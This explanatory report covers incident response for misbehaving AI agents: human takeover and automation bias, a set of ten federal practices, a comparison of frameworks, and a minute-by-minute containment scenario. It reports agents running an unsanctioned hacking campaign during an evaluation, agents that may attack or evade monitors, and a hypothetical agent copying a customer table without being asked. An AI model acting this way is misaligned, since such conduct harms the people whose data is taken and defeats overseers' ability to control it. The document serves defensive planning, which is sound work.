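Hugging Face cut off the intruders a week before it learned whose agents they were. OpenAI's staff knew enough to stop the evaluation on 27 June but decided not to. The July campaign peaked at an estimated rate of about 32 actions a minute. At that rate, the agents would take about 160 actions if a person stopped them within five minutes of being paged, and about 1,900 if that person first spent an hour trying to work out what was happening.

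Once the agents have stopped, the main harm from a slow investigation is lost work, which can still be serious. If an agent schedules a hospital's staff, for example, someone has to do the scheduling by hand in the meantime, so the fallback procedure also needs to include a manual version of the service.

To stop the agents completely, staff have to know where they are running. Cutting off more than seems necessary reduces the risk of overlooking one, as OpenAI did with a version of its research model.

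Even a fast human response is too late for harm that takes seconds. Nobody can stop a payment that an agent has already sent. For such cases the operator needs a limit that works without a decision during the incident, such as a maximum payment size for the agent's account.

### How well people perform when they take over

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that a person who watches an automatic system has to take over when it fails, which requires skills that deteriorate when people don't use them. The person needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced industrial operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with as few adjustments as possible, while inexperienced operators made the output swing above and below the target.

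Automation takes away the easy cases that would give people practice and leaves them with the hard ones. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. An investigator who has spent a year approving an AI analyst's timelines will probably be slow to build one from raw logs, and she will have to do it in the cases that the analyst couldn't handle.

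People can also make mistakes while the tool is still working. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and was very reliable but not perfect. They did worse at monitoring than participants without the aid. They missed events that the computer didn't flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them. An investigator might likewise approve an AI analyst's explanation without opening the log that disproves it.

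There is less evidence that using AI makes people worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined records from four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

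| Period | Procedures without AI | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate at which the doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later procedures. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69).

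However, the study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed for seasonal or other reasons. All the data came from one country. Only 19 doctors did the procedures, and the confidence interval matches the one calculated by treating all 1,443 procedures as independent. Procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

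The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced, but spotting a growth on a screen is quite unlike reconstructing an attack. The study gives operators a good reason to measure their own investigators' skills, though it is a poor basis for predicting how much those skills will decline.

Regular practice should help. An operator could have people investigate one alarm in ten without AI, then compare their results with the AI analyst's. With 50 investigations a year and five investigators, each person would get only one unassisted case a year, so the operator would also need simulated ones. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and hands-on drills that measure response times. To reduce automation bias, investigators can write down their own conclusion about a key fact before they see the AI analyst's.

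### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The table draws on the agencies' text and on summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Stage | Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents minimal access, use machines once, and build ways to terminate agents quickly |
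| Prepare | 2. Response readiness | Run drills, score severity, and give outsiders a way to report incidents |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the host machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Validating monitors | Attack the monitors in tests, and keep agents away from monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep model weights, training checkpoints and logs; have people verify key facts |
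| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment checks | Verify and strengthen the controls before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify them, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
| Report | 9. Government | Make the reports the law requires, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

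Practice 4 matters most for the tools that raise alarms, since agents may attack or evade a monitor. Under Practice 1, operators testing monitors and other controls should use AI as the attacker only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. This restriction is sensible because the July incident began with an evaluation of hacking ability. Operators also need a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, and they can connect that policy to a regular test alarm.

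Keeping reasoning traces and rejected tool calls as evidence may conflict with a company's other duties, because they can contain personal data that it would otherwise have to delete. The lawyers writing in National Law Review recommend reconciling the evidence practices with privacy and retention rules before an incident. They expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, even though compliance is voluntary. No court ruling yet supports that prediction.

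An executive of the security vendor Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the practices leave outside victims exposed. The practices do cover notifying victims, including companies whose systems an agent used only to reach another target. But an operator can't notify a victim until it discovers the incident, which took Anthropic 72 days in the Philadelphia case. Until then, the victim has to detect and contain the attack on its own, and guidance for operators is of little help.

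Victims also need technical details that companies often withhold. In Manifold Security's collection of 59 incidents, 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. Only 12% gave the exact model and version, which victims need so they can choose an unrelated model for cross-checks. The criticism is therefore fair about what victims lack, but the agencies wrote these practices for operators and would need separate guidance for victims.

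CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 fills part of this gap. It covers criminals and other attackers who use AI agents, not control incidents, but a victim can follow most of its advice without knowing whether anyone instructed the agents. CISA recommends sending logs to a separate platform, protecting them from tampering, and naming people who may carry out containment actions the organisation has already approved and tested.

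### How other frameworks compare

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) proposes a system called AI-IRS, which judges an organisation by how well it can observe an AI system and how well it can control it. An organisation that can control a system but not observe it tends to shut down more than necessary, because it can't find the faulty part. The institute wants operators to isolate the smallest affected part and keep the rest running.

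The Japanese approach is reasonable for a company whose customers depend on its AI system, as is the federal advice to pause similar agents for a laboratory testing dangerous abilities, where a mistaken stop mostly delays research. Without the analyst model, an operator can observe less, so the fallback should usually be a broader stop, even at a company that normally follows the Japanese approach.

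The Japan AI Safety Institute would also give AI a larger role. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an AI system traces a fault to wrongly labelled training data, and automated software then repairs the model before any person intervenes. The institute presents its work as a discussion of needs and perspectives, not a list of best practices, and provides no evidence that such a system would identify the cause correctly. Its proposal for a separate control interface that keeps working during a failure is more immediately useful, since people taking over would need one.

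In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer carries out the order. Legal staff are accountable for external communications. The coalition also warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools, and suggests running these tools in isolation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that build these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty will be binding once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, but it will probably cover few incident-response tools. A system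 can count as high-risk because it is a safety component, but according to the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components.

| Framework | Intended users | Containment | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal practices | Organisations that train or test capable agents | Stop affected runs and pause similar agents | Verify key facts; approve the restart |
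| Coalition for Secure AI | Companies that build or use AI | Suit the action to the system, for example by disabling an agent's tools | Fill named roles; review flagged activity |
| Japan's AI-IRS | Organisations that use AI in their business | Isolate the smallest affected part | May come in after an automated response |
| CISA alert | Organisations under attack by agents | Use tested actions approved in advance | Authorised staff carry out the actions |
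| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that build high-risk systems | Provide a safe way to stop | Can override or stop the system |

All of these depend on people still being able to stop the AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency protocols to handle larger failures, in which human oversight no longer constrains the system.

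### One hour without the analyst model

Suppose the company whose agent copied the customer table runs 12 maintenance agents, which share one account and reach the internet through one gateway. The company uses a hosted model to analyse its alarms. It also has a private model, but that takes three hours to start. The incident commander may stop the agents without further approval if the expected cost is below $50,000. The company assigns the other roles as in the Coalition for Secure AI's example.

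| Minute | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor | Pauses the agent after the copy and pages the duty engineer |
| 4 | Duty engineer | Finds that the provider has withdrawn the analyst model; learns from the colleague who set the task that nobody asked for a copy; calls the commander |
| 6 | Incident commander | Declares an incident and orders the rehearsed stop |
| 8 | Duty engineer | Disables the shared account and closes the gateway, which also delays the nightly backup |
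| 12 | Second engineer | Finds a scheduled cloud job still uploading data and revokes its token |
| 15 | Second engineer | Copies the traces and logs and records their hashes |
| 25 | Three reviewers | Read the trace around the copy, sample other sessions and search all of them for the storage address |
| 45 | Legal officer | Learns from the storage log that someone downloaded the table; begins the required notices |
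| 50 | Communications lead | Phones the storage service and asks it to lock the copy |
| 60 | Incident commander | Records what staff know and don't know, and keeps the agents stopped |

The commander's authority saves the most time. At minute 6, staff knew only that one agent had made a copy nobody requested. If the commander had needed an explanation or a director's permission, the other 11 agents would have kept running during the wait. The stop missed the cloud job because that job didn't use the shared account or the gateway. The engineer found it by checking the storage service's log instead of trusting the confirmation that the account was disabled.

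The reviewers have 400 other sessions from that week. At two minutes a session, three people can read 30 in 20 minutes. They find no misconduct in those 30, but it could still be present in up to about 10% of the others. Their text search finds two more sessions that used the storage address, and both are ordinary backups. After an hour, the company knows that its data has left and that the uploads have stopped, but not why the agent copied the data. The private model can help answer that two hours later, using the preserved files.

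The legal officer can't wait for the investigation to finish before reporting an incident. In the EU, for example, a company usually has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it. The first notice can list what the company doesn't yet know.

### Conditions for restart

The federal practices call for several checks before agents resume work, and for a written record of the decision and the remaining risk. For this company, they could become five conditions:

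- Staff have rebuilt the agents' environment from verified copies, replaced the credentials and closed the route that the cloud job used.
- Each control works when staff deliberately trigger it. The gateway blocks a forbidden upload, the monitor raises an alarm, the logs record both events and the stop command halts a test agent.
- When staff replay the incident, the new controls block the copy. They also let a requested backup through.
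- The analyst model is available again, or staff have tested a replacement on old incidents.
- A named senior manager has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

At minute 60, the company meets none of these conditions. Removing duplicate customer records can wait, so the company loses little by keeping the agents stopped. A company whose agents handle emergency calls would have to have people answer them while it carried out the same checks.

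Replaying one trace shows only that the controls would stop that sequence of actions, and an agent may act differently next time. Staff should therefore vary the destination, the command and the agent's stated reason. Even if the controls catch ten independent variations, their true miss rate could be as high as 26%. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases under closer monitoring. The company could begin with one agent on a copy of the database, then give it access to the live database, and restart the other 11 only after a week without a serious alarm.

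The senior manager may be under commercial pressure to approve the restart. The agencies recommend independent auditors, whose findings would make it harder for the manager to sign while a check was still failing.

If the provider never restores the analyst model, the company may be able to investigate by hand. With 400 sessions a week and a false positive rate of 1%, its monitor would raise about four false alarms a week. If each takes a person a day to investigate, one full-time investigator could keep up. With ten times as many agents, the company would need about eight investigators, a replacement model, or fewer agents.
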